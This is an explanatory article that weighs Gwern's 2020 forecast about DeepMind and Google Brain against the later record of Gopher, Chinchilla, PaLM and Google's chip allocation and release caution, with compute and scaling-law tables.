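# Gwern's 2020 prediction about DeepMind, Google Brain and GPT-3-style scaling

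## What did Gwern predict in 2020, and why?

Gwern Branwen is an independent writer who publishes long essays on artificial intelligence, statistics and psychology on his website, under the name Gwern. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, had the money, hardware and people to build something like GPT-3, a language model from the much smaller laboratory OpenAI, but had not done so because they did not believe in the idea behind it. He wrote that they would not admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". This prediction is more specific than the common summary, that Google's laboratories would fall behind and then copy OpenAI, and the difference matters for judging whether he was right.

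A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had much the same design as the previous year's GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Gwern was impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which implies that GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

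DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was best known by 2020 for game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. Google Brain was Google's in-house research group. The two were separate until Google merged them in April 2023, and Gwern gave a different reason for each to stay out of GPT-3-style scaling. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit funded by donations, but by 2020 it had set up a for-profit subsidiary to bring in investors.

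The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks become more capable, and perhaps generally intelligent, mainly by growing larger and training on more data with more compute. In what Gwern calls its strong form, once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern came to this view late. He was highly sceptical in the 2000s, and even shortly before GPT-3 he thought that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and the gains had not tailed off.

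### When he wrote it

Gwern's essay is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, as he notes in his follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). The essay began as a section of his newsletter for that month, *May 2020 News*, but he wrote the passage on Google later. Most of it first appeared as a comment on the forum LessWrong, under Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), posted on 27 July. Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. Gwern was replying to a reader who asked what had stopped Google from training such models already, perhaps in private, given that its people were not stupid and had invented the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3.

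Gwern then worked the comment into the essay, under the heading "Prospects", and kept adding to it. In one parenthesis he writes that it is a quarter of a year after GPT-3, which would be around the end of August. At the end he writes that as of 26 October 2020, by his count 152 days after GPT-3, no other dense model had come near it or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He also added the term "weak scaling hypothesis", his name for DeepMind's position. A fair date for the prediction is therefore late July to late October 2020. By then Gwern had watched the field react to GPT-3 for months, so the forecast was less speculative than one made on launch day would have been.

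Some of the additions are much later. "Prospects" opens with the question of whether GPT-3 will start an arms race towards models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robotics data. The bracketed answer that follows, "Roughly, yes", is signed "Editor 2025-10-19" and was written with five years of hindsight. In 2020 Gwern left the question open at that point, and elsewhere in the essay he leaned towards no. He has annotated the 2022 follow-up in the same way.

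### The argument

Gwern started from what he called a hardware overhang, meaning that the computers needed for much larger models already existed but nobody was using them for that. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and thought a model with trillions of parameters was possible for $10 million to $100 million. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind had already used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, as GPT-3 required. Jones put Google's yearly research and development budget at about $20 billion, which is four thousand times GPT-3's training cost. Gwern reasoned that if there was enough money and hardware, the limit had to be human.

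Gwern thought Google Brain was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" to spend heavily on a speculative idea, though he allowed that the team around the researcher Quoc V. Le sometimes surprised him. Google had just built GShard, a translation model with far more parameters than GPT-3. But GShard is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Gwern thought such a model was more like a few hundred shallow networks glued together, and supposed that Google Brain had built it mostly with Google Translate in mind.

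DeepMind did want to build general intelligence and did use a great deal of compute, but Gwern thought it held the weak scaling hypothesis. On this view, researchers must first find the right algorithms, in effect reproducing a mammalian brain module by module, and can then scale each module. No special ingredient separates a human from a rat, so a laboratory that reaches rat-level general intelligence has done most of the work. Compute is useful for finding algorithms and for scaling up those that prove themselves, as AlphaZero had in board games and AlphaStar in the video game StarCraft II. Training one plain network on a huge amount of text to see what emerges has no place in this approach. Gwern considered Agent57, a DeepMind system for Atari games that combined many separate techniques, typical of it. He also thought DeepMind saw no need to hurry, because it had Google's money, a large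 share of the field's talent and a body of private code that it regarded as protection from competitors.

OpenAI had no patron like Google, so it could not be as patient as DeepMind. It made what Gwern calls a startup-like bet on the strong hypothesis, expecting simple methods at large scale to produce striking capabilities, which would attract funding for more scale. If the bet failed, OpenAI would have lost little, because it could not have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's approach.

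He therefore concludes that competitors could replicate OpenAI's work "relatively easily", though he warns against underestimating the tinkering involved. But he argues that they lacked "the courage of their convictions", and that no amount of money or hardware could fix that.

Gwern cites no inside source for what the two laboratories believed, and he hedges the central statement with "as far as I can tell". His evidence was the tone of machine-learning researchers on Twitter, the criticism that followed each OpenAI release, and the absence of large dense models from anyone else. The first two show that scaling was unpopular in the field, but not what the managers of DeepMind or Google Brain thought. He was unsure about Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder whose earlier forecasts had relied heavily on growth in compute. Other readers of *Are we in an AI overhang?* raised different doubts. One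 recalled that Google Brain had taken only half a year to build T5, a model eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key component of progress. Another could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for, which would give Google a commercial reason to hold back even if it believed in scaling.

### Five claims

The passage runs several statements together, and they can be right or wrong separately. The table splits them into five.

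| Claim | What Gwern held in 2020 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither DeepMind nor Google Brain has a rival to GPT-3 under way. | A dense model of comparable training compute in preparation at either laboratory at the time |
| 2 | The cause is disbelief in scaling. | Signs that the people in charge did believe in it and that something else held them back |
| 3 | DeepMind will go on module by module for another decade or two and never "bet the company". | DeepMind putting most of its effort into one large general model well before 2030 |
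| 4 | Rivals will not try to overtake OpenAI until it is too late. | A serious attempt that came in time, above all one that succeeded |
| 5 | GPT-3 is unlikely to change many research philosophies or start an arms race. | Many organisations reordering their research around large models because of GPT-3, or racing one another to build them |

He attached no probability to any of them, and the "decade or two" is the only span of time he gave.

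Claim 1 depends on what Gwern meant by "they do not have any such thing". In the essay, he asks whether a "GPT-4-equivalent" is being developed inside either laboratory, then says that they lack a vision, and then uses this phrase, which could refer to the model or the vision. The LessWrong comment shows that he meant the model, since he uses the same words there to answer a question about models on the scale of GPT-3 that Google might have trained in private. But his evidence could not establish the claim. By his rule of thumb, given in a footnote, even a newly released research paper is more than six months behind the best unpublished work. GPT-3 was only five months old on 26 October, so a rival project could have been well advanced without anyone outside knowing. This makes the starting date of DeepMind's Gopher important.

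Claim 2 may be wrong even if claim 1 is right, because an explanation can be wrong even when what it explains is real. The meaning of "believe" also matters. Gwern thought DeepMind doubted that compute plus a simple architecture would be enough, not that it doubted the value of compute. Evidence that DeepMind spent heavily on hardware therefore does not refute him.

In claim 3, the "decade or two" is strictly Gwern's guess at how long DeepMind's programme would need "if all goes well". We can safely infer that he expected DeepMind to stick to the programme, because he goes on to say "slow and steady wins the race" and tells readers they will not see DeepMind stake everything on a moonshot. He did not consider the case in which Google, rather than DeepMind, decides to make that bet.

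"Too late" in claim 4 is the vaguest and most important phrase in the passage. It most naturally means that rivals could no longer catch up with OpenAI, because of the cycle he describes there, in which results bring in money and the money pays for scale. On that reading, a rival that starts late and still catches up refutes him, but a late starter's failure supports him only if lateness was the reason. He may also have had in mind the arrival of general intelligence, after which second place would matter little. In that case, the claim could remain unresolved for many years.

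Claim 5 comes from the essay's opening summary, not from "Prospects". It concerns GPT-3's effect on other organisations and does not mean that scaling would stop. Gwern expected "further scaling" by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but did not say who would do it. He told readers to watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" would join in. He already counted DeepMind and Google Brain among the usual suspects, along with Microsoft, Nvidia and Facebook. This seems at odds with the charge that Google's laboratories dismissed scaling. It also means that whether other organisations joined in is relevant to claim 5 but is little evidence for or against claims 1 to 4.

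### Did he predict that they would copy?

Gwern never plainly says in this passage that DeepMind or Google Brain will adopt OpenAI's approach, so attributing that forecast to him requires an inference. He says competitors could have "replicated" it "if they wished", which is a claim about ability. The closest he comes to predicting imitation is the phrase "until it's too late", which suggests that they will eventually try, though people also use such phrases bitterly to mean never. In the same sentence he describes the rivals as too set in their ways "to ever admit fault". A few lines later he adapts St Augustine's prayer for chastity, so that researchers ask for scale and compute, "but not yet". Augustine did eventually convert, so the joke fits a late change of heart somewhat better than a permanent refusal.

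The quotation Gwern placed at the head of "Prospects" suggests the missing step. It is from *The Human Use of Human Beings* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener argued that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it, and once the world knows, others will find it more or less independently in "a matter of merely a few years". Applied to GPT-3, this argument implies that others would soon imitate it. OpenAI had published its result and Google had the scientists and the facilities, so Google should have had its own version by about 2023 or 2024.

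Gwern then argues the opposite of Wiener's point, that rivals know of GPT-3 and could match it but decline to. Below Wiener's quotation he also put one from OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, who says that conviction was missing in the earlier history of neural networks. The rest of the passage develops Sutskever's point. Gwern does not comment on the conflict between the two quotations.

They are compatible if a demonstration works only on people who accept it as one. Nobody could look at Hiroshima and conclude that the bomb was a dead end, but a researcher in 2020 could look at GPT-3 and see an expensive imitation of intelligence, and Gwern complained that most did. The lag Wiener described would then start when researchers stopped disbelieving the result, not when OpenAI published it. Whether the lag was short or fatal would depend on how long that took and how far ahead OpenAI was by then, and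 Gwern gave no figure for either.

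## How soon did DeepMind and Google Brain train models on GPT-3's scale?

DeepMind began training a dense language model larger than GPT-3 within a month of 26 October 2020, when Gwern noted that nobody had come near GPT-3. DeepMind kept the model private for a year, so Gwern still seemed right about DeepMind until December 2021. Google Brain was slower, and Google's first dense model that clearly surpassed GPT-3 came out in April 2022.

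### Gopher

DeepMind's model was Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips. A continuous run of that length, just over 38 days, must have started between 1 and 23 November. The first days of the month are unlikely, because November was also when DeepMind collected the web pages that supplied nearly half of the training mix.

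DeepMind began preparing earlier. Gopher was far too big to fit in one chip's memory, so the engineers needed software to split it across thousands of chips, and the team spent several months of 2020 gathering 10.5 terabytes of text. Claim 1, that neither laboratory had a rival to GPT-3 under way, was therefore wrong about DeepMind by the time of the October note.

The evidence for late July 2020, when Gwern first made the claim, is one person's recollection. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022, that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived. His remark does not show how large a model the team had in mind before GPT-3 appeared.

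Gopher, which DeepMind announced on 8 December 2021, was a serious rival to GPT-3. It scored 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against GPT-3's 43.9%, and it beat the best published language-model result on 100 of 124 tasks. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), in *Language modelling at scale*, presented the work as "part of a broader portfolio of AI research", which does not suggest that DeepMind was changing course.

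Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, allowing about three months after training for evaluation and writing. Irving told him that DeepMind withheld the model, its data and its training code to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further safety work, and Cottier guessed that DeepMind published late for the same reason. OpenAI also seems to have waited. Cottier's best guess, with low confidence, was that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) introduced it.

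DeepMind's lag therefore depends on which dates one compares. The two publications were a little over 18 months apart. The two training runs ended about 14 months apart, if Cottier's guess about GPT-3 is right. Gopher's training ended only seven months after GPT-3's publication, and this gap is the best measure of how quickly DeepMind could respond to what OpenAI had shown.

### Was Gopher a copy?

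The method was very close to OpenAI's. Rae and colleagues took the architecture of GPT-2, changed how it normalises its internal values and represents the positions of tokens, and trained it on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. They wrote that they had "taken a well established architecture and pushed model scale". Gwern had thought DeepMind would not do this. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 277*, Clark (2021) called Gopher the company's "response to GPT-3". Cottier quotes the Gopher paper as saying that GPT-3 inspired the work. The paper's introduction makes a weaker statement, crediting GPT-3 with achieving the gains that earlier scaling laws had predicted.

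Irving's account suggests that DeepMind already had a project of its own, which GPT-3 then made faster and perhaps larger. He said the early scale-up was meant to serve "communication and recursion-based alignment schemes", which are ways of keeping AI systems safe by having them discuss a task with people or split it into parts that people can check. These schemes need a model that is good with language, and someone could want such a model without thinking that scale alone leads to general intelligence. But Irving added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

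Cottier tried to estimate how much faster. He first asked when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, and combined three answers:

- The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- The upper range of that trend, where the most expensive models lie, pointed to July 2020, with a weight of 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year, which pointed to May 2021. This had a weight of 20%.

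The weighted average had GPT-3 arriving 11 months earlier than expected. Cottier then lowered that figure, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 had not been surprising. He estimated that GPT-3 sped up language-model scaling at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

The interval is wide because, as he says, he knew almost nothing about either laboratory's plans. On the central estimate, DeepMind would have finished something like Gopher in mid-2021 without GPT-3, and even on the upper estimate it would have done so by mid-2022. If either estimate is roughly right, DeepMind was already heading towards large language models, and Gwern misjudged its direction as well as its speed.

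### Google Brain's sparse and dense models

Google Brain's record is harder to judge because its largest models were mixtures of experts. The reader who cited T5 against Gwern as proof that Google could scale quickly also said they would not be surprised by a trillion-parameter model from Google in 2020. This was nearly right, since in January 2021 Google published the Switch Transformer, which has about 1.7 trillion parameters.

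But T5 had only 11 billion parameters, and the Switch Transformer, like GShard before it, uses a small fraction of its parameters for each token. GLaM, a similar Google model from December 2021, has 1.2 trillion parameters. Each of its expert layers holds 64 experts, and a gating network picks two of them for each token, so GLaM uses only 97 billion parameters at a time, little more than half of GPT-3's 175 billion. Clark warned readers not to think of it as six times larger than GPT-3. According to Rae and colleagues, the Switch Transformer took less compute to train than Gopher. GLaM took a third as much as GPT-3.

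A sparse design is partly a way to avoid the expense of scale, so the trillion-parameter models do not show that Google was willing to spend on scale as OpenAI had. They also do not show that Google was behind, since GLaM equalled or beat GPT-3 on 80% of the tasks Google tested it on without examples. By December 2021 Google had matched GPT-3's results with less training compute. It was still unclear whether mixtures of experts were a detour. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) noted that the advantage of mixtures of experts seemed to shrink at very large sizes, but that this finding came from an analysis with a fixed amount of training data, which may have understated the benefit.

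Gwern missed one dense Google model in his October count because he counted parameters. Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, four months before GPT-3, had only 2.6 billion parameters. But its training compute is listed in the database that Cottier used as 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's.

Google's next large dense model was LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model built for conversation. The pretrained version existed by September 2021, when Google published a model derived from it. Cottier counted it as GPT-3-like, meaning a dense pretrained language model with training compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater, but thought it probably performed worse than GPT-3. Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Cottier estimated that Google produced it 18 months after GPT-3's publication, which would mean late 2021, and a person at an AI company told him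 that Google had probably held back the paper for a couple of months.

None of this shows that Google Brain was preparing in 2020 to train a dense model to rival GPT-3. Claim 1 may well have been true of Google Brain, although Gwern had no way of knowing.

### How much compute the models used

Parameter counts are a poor guide even among dense models, as Meena shows. The table applies the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens.

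| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 | 8 |

For GPT-3, the rule matches OpenAI's figure of 3.1 × 10²³. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues give 6.31 × 10²³, which is higher than the rule's figure because it includes recalculating intermediate results that the system had discarded to save memory. This added 33%. Hoffmann and colleagues put the same run at 5.76 × 10²³. Depending on the estimate, Gopher took between 1.6 and 2 times as much compute as GPT-3.

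### Chinchilla and the mistake in GPT-3's recipe

Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in March 2022, used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. DeepMind used it to test whether OpenAI had been right to prioritize larger models over more training data.

In its January 2020 scaling-law paper, OpenAI advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more tokens. Most large models that followed grew in size but were still trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters and normally falls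 during a run. OpenAI had used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended at that point, which distorted the comparison between size and data.

They summarised their results in a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give these values:

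| Model | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| PaLM | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.92 |

Gopher's extra 105 billion parameters reduced the already small penalty for limited model size but not the larger penalty for limited data. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss slightly, but its additional training data lowered it by much more. PaLM, which Google published the following month, still had fewer than two tokens per parameter, and its predicted loss is barely below Chinchilla's although it used more than four times the compute. Cottier used the formula to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute.

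The values for OpenAI's and Google's models are only rough, because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the data, questions the confidence intervals that DeepMind reported for the fit. The main result does not depend on the exact constants, because DeepMind built the model and tested it. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and took less compute to run. The result became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model for much longer.

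Less than two years after GPT-3, DeepMind had found a better way to scale plain language models than the one OpenAI had used. This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's view that DeepMind was too set in its ways to take scaling seriously.

### Did GPT-3 start an arms race?

Andy Jones, by contrast, had expected Google to respond within months with a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3. Nine months after his post, a reader pointed out that nobody had published anything close. Jones agreed and called his post "pretty 'shrill'". He had assumed other people were about as impressed by GPT-3 as he was, and now saw himself as an outlier. He still believed the money and hardware existed, but said convincing those who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

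That is close to Gwern's view of the obstacle, and Gwern better predicted the size of the response. Jones still saw a substantial chance of a project ten times larger within 18 months. PaLM came near that, with eight times GPT-3's compute. But the next largest dense model in Hoffmann and colleagues' list, Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, used less than three times GPT-3's compute.

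Gwern did less well on how many organisations would respond. Claim 5 was that an arms race was unlikely, and his "critical indicator" was whether anyone beyond the usual suspects would take part. Cottier searched for GPT-3-like models up to 1 September 2022 and found 13, including GPT-3 itself. Seven came from OpenAI or from companies on Gwern's list: two each from DeepMind and Google, one from Microsoft and Nvidia, and one from Meta, as Facebook had by then renamed itself. The other six came from newcomers:

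- Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperClova in May 2021.
- AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had reportedly raised only $34.5 million, announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo that August.
- Inspur and Baidu, two Chinese companies, followed with Yuan 1.0 in October and ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December.
- BigScience, an open collaboration started by the company Hugging Face with French public computing resources, released BLOOM in 2022.
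- Tsinghua University in Beijing announced GLM-130B in August 2022.

A few of these are doubtful. Estimates of HyperClova's compute differ by a factor of ten, and Cottier was only 50% confident that it was as capable as GPT-3. Most of them also weren't attempts to reproduce GPT-3, but changed the language, the size or the training method. Cottier found two projects that clearly aimed to reproduce it. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B in May 2022, while the volunteer group EleutherAI ran short of computing power.

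The timing still suggests that GPT-3 was the cause. No other developer announced such a model for a year, and then new ones appeared every few months. Cottier's case studies indicated that a project needed well under a year, so most of these projects probably began after GPT-3 came out. By Gwern's indicator, claim 5 had failed by the end of 2021. But the race Jones feared, to models a hundred times larger, had not happened.

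### Gwern's view in 2022

In 2022, Gwern wrote in the same LessWrong thread that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020", citing Chinchilla and PaLM. He thought DeepMind had done so "fairly quickly", given when it had apparently started Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. He still thought mixtures of experts had been a distraction. He was pleased for both laboratories but had not "really expected otherwise", because the results had kept coming after GPT-3.

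In 2020 he had written as if he expected otherwise. He had called the rivals too "hidebound" to admit fault before it was too late, and had given DeepMind's modular programme another decade or two. The most charitable reading of the later remark is that he expected the rivals to resist GPT-3 alone but to be persuaded by the successes that followed. This could explain Google Brain's path to PaLM, but it doesn't explain Gopher, which DeepMind was training within six months of GPT-3's publication, before most of those successes.

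By 2022 he had also come to think that "top-down organizational constraints" were probably a bigger problem for the two laboratories than doubts about scaling, because the labs seemed unable to ship products and kept losing researchers to startups.

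## Was disbelief in scaling what held them back?

Disbelief in scaling held DeepMind and Google Brain back, but less than Gwern thought in 2020. The head of DeepMind doubted that a model could learn much about the world from text, and Google did not make large language models a priority. But senior people at Google Brain had wanted to build very large networks for years and could not get enough chips. Once both labs had models that rivaled GPT-3, caution about releasing them mattered more than doubt about scaling.

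There are four alternatives to claim 2, that disbelief in scaling held the labs back. Gwern's claim was about training large models, so an explanation that covers only the decision to release them does not replace his.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Disbelief in scaling | Leaders reject large models on scientific grounds, even cheap and private ones, and change course when results show that scale works. |
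| Compute split among many teams | Researchers who believe in scale cannot gather enough chips, and large models follow once someone assigns chips centrally. |
| No obvious product | Google pays for language models that improve its existing products, and larger general ones wait for signs of demand. |
| Fear of harmful or false output | The laboratories train large models and keep them private, whether or not the models threaten search. |
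| A search business to protect | Google holds back whatever might replace a search, and stops holding back when a rival offers it. |

### What DeepMind's founders believed

The best evidence for claim 2 comes from DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Sebastian Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and UX Magazine published an excerpt from the resulting book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby recalls that DeepMind's founding business plan listed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses" the idea that language is intelligence expressed. The plan predates GPT-3 by about a decade, so hindsight cannot have shaped it.

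Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for his doubts. One was what he called the grounding problem. He thought someone who had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot but would not understand that a dropped glass smashes or what it feels like to lift one. To understand such things, a system would have to act in the world, through a robot body or inside a game-like simulation. The other reason was the variety of human behaviour. He would once have guessed that describing it took something like 10⁵⁰ bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10¹³, because the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of them.

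Only the second of these is a doubt about scaling. A person could accept the grounding problem and still expect a huge, simple network trained in a rich enough simulation to become intelligent. But if human behaviour had been as varied as Hassabis supposed, a model trained on text would have run out of data long before it became useful. Gwern's 2020 list of ways that scaling might have failed included a similar worry, that models might have needed to be "100 orders of magnitude" larger. So Gwern was right that the head of DeepMind doubted OpenAI's approach, though the doubt was as much about text as about the need to build a brain module by module.

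These conversations took place after ChatGPT appeared, and an honest scientific mistake is easier to admit than slowness. Hassabis has, however, openly changed his mind. He now thinks language models get some grounding from the people hired to test them, and he calls the models "unreasonably effective". He also says that fourteen trillion words might instead have produced something "pathetic".

Shane Legg, another founder, fits claim 2 badly. Gwern guessed in a footnote that Legg still expected growing compute to bring general intelligence by about 2028. Elsewhere in the essay, he listed Legg and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever among the few people who had foreseen what large networks would do. So by Gwern's own account, one of DeepMind's leaders believed in scaling. DeepMind also trained Gopher in 2020 despite Hassabis's doubts about language. Those doubts probably did more to keep language models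 as one project among many than to prevent DeepMind from building them.

### Google Brain's believers and their chips

Jeff Dean, who built up Google Brain, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks across many processors. He told the AI podcast Latent Space in 2026 that when he took up neural networks at Google in late 2011, he wanted to "scale up the size of neural networks we can train". His colleague Noam Shazeer, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits with inventing or co-inventing both the transformer and the mixture of experts, was talking about trillion-parameter models by 2017. Gwern acknowledged Dean's "history & enthusiasm" in 2022.

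Gwern had treated GShard, one of Google Brain's sparse models, as the work of practical people who wanted a better translation service. But Dean describes a larger ambition behind Pathways, the Google project that led to PaLM. The goal was one very large, sparse model that could do many things and would activate different parts for different tasks. That goal reflects a belief in scale, though not in dense models. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern observed that the best models of 2025 included mixtures of experts, although they barely resembled the Switch Transformer.

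David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's language-model work for about a year before founding the startup Adept in January 2022. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he says he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Shazeer would get there first. At Google he learned why that hadn't happened. Google Brain ran a "Brain Credit Marketplace", which gave each researcher credits to spend on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. Luan says Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and adds, "then I think they would have destroyed us".

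Chips had once been easier to get. Oriol Vinyals, who worked at Google Brain before moving to DeepMind, remembers an early project that ran out of processors. He told Dean, who doubled the team's capacity by changing a number on an internal site. Vinyals tells the story in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a transcript of a 2026 conversation among the leaders of Google's Gemini project. Dean says this stopped because exponential growth in demand caught up with them.

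Luan's account has two weaknesses. He joined Google after OpenAI had built GPT-3, so he saw the marketplace only from about 2021, and he doesn't establish that it was equally rigid in 2019. He was also running a startup when he gave the interview, so it suited him to say that a focused company beats a large one. But Dean, who had no such reason to criticise Google, also says it was "silly" to divide up the company's researchers and chips. The order in which the laboratories trained their models is also consistent with Luan's account. DeepMind, whose chief doubted language models, trained Gopher within months of GPT-3, while Google Brain, which had Dean and Shazeer, took longer to train a dense model of that size.

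But Google chose its rule for sharing chips, and it had more than enough resources to make an exception. The marketplace explains why researchers could not put together a giant training run themselves, but not why nobody above them ordered one.

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Ben Cottier that Google "clearly had the resources" to make something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she was not sure it would have been a priority. Cottier concluded that Google was slower mainly because people there found language-model scaling "relatively uninteresting". He ranked OpenAI first, DeepMind second and Google third by how much attention they paid to the subject. He based the ranking partly on how soon each of them produced a model, which is what the ranking should explain, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. He also said that DeepMind's researchers might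 have seen the potential as clearly as OpenAI's did, and that OpenAI may just have been more willing to bet on it. If so, DeepMind believed in scaling but lacked what Gwern called the courage of its convictions.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has come closest to conceding claim 2. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he tells a Stanford audience that Google "for sure messed up". In his view, the company underinvested after publishing the transformer paper in 2017, did not take the work seriously enough and did not necessarily put money into scaling the compute. Brin later came out of retirement to work on Gemini, so he may not have witnessed all the decisions he criticised.

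In the same talk, Brin said that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the past decade, and he compared extra compute to dessert after the main course. He also said that companies like Google would never turn down being at the frontier of compute. In late 2025, Google was spending enormous sums on scale even though one of its founders did not consider scale the main cause of progress. If a company can invest that heavily without the conviction Gwern described, a lack of conviction does not fully explain why it failed to invest earlier.

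### The chatbots Google kept private

Brin gave a second reason in the same answer: Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". The histories of two chatbots support his account. Meena began as a side project of De Freitas, an engineer then working on YouTube. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that it was kept secret for years while he and other researchers improved its answers, and that some employees worried about the risks.

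When Google published a paper on its chatbot Meena in early 2020, the team wanted to give outsiders limited access, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to 9to5Google (2023), Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said it had gone through many reviews and Google had kept it from wider release for various reasons over the years. Search Engine Land reports that executives also feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion. Both outlets were summarising the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation, so their accounts are not independent.

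Google had already trained Meena when it refused to release it, and it still went on to build the much larger LaMDA. Fear of releasing models therefore cannot explain a failure to train them, though it may have had an indirect effect. Under a system like the one Luan describes, a researcher would have struggled to persuade twenty colleagues to give up their chips for a model that nobody outside Google would be allowed to use.

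The lack of an obvious product explains less. Dean's interviewer at Latent Space reminded him that Google had put its own language model, BERT, into search almost as soon as it existed, and Vinyals recalls that many machine-learning models went into products before Gemini. One reader of Andy Jones's LessWrong post suggested that GPT-3's numerical representations of text could be worth billions to Google for search and advertising. But Google lacked a use for a large general model within its existing business. The use that eventually mattered was a chatbot, which the Meena team had already proposed.

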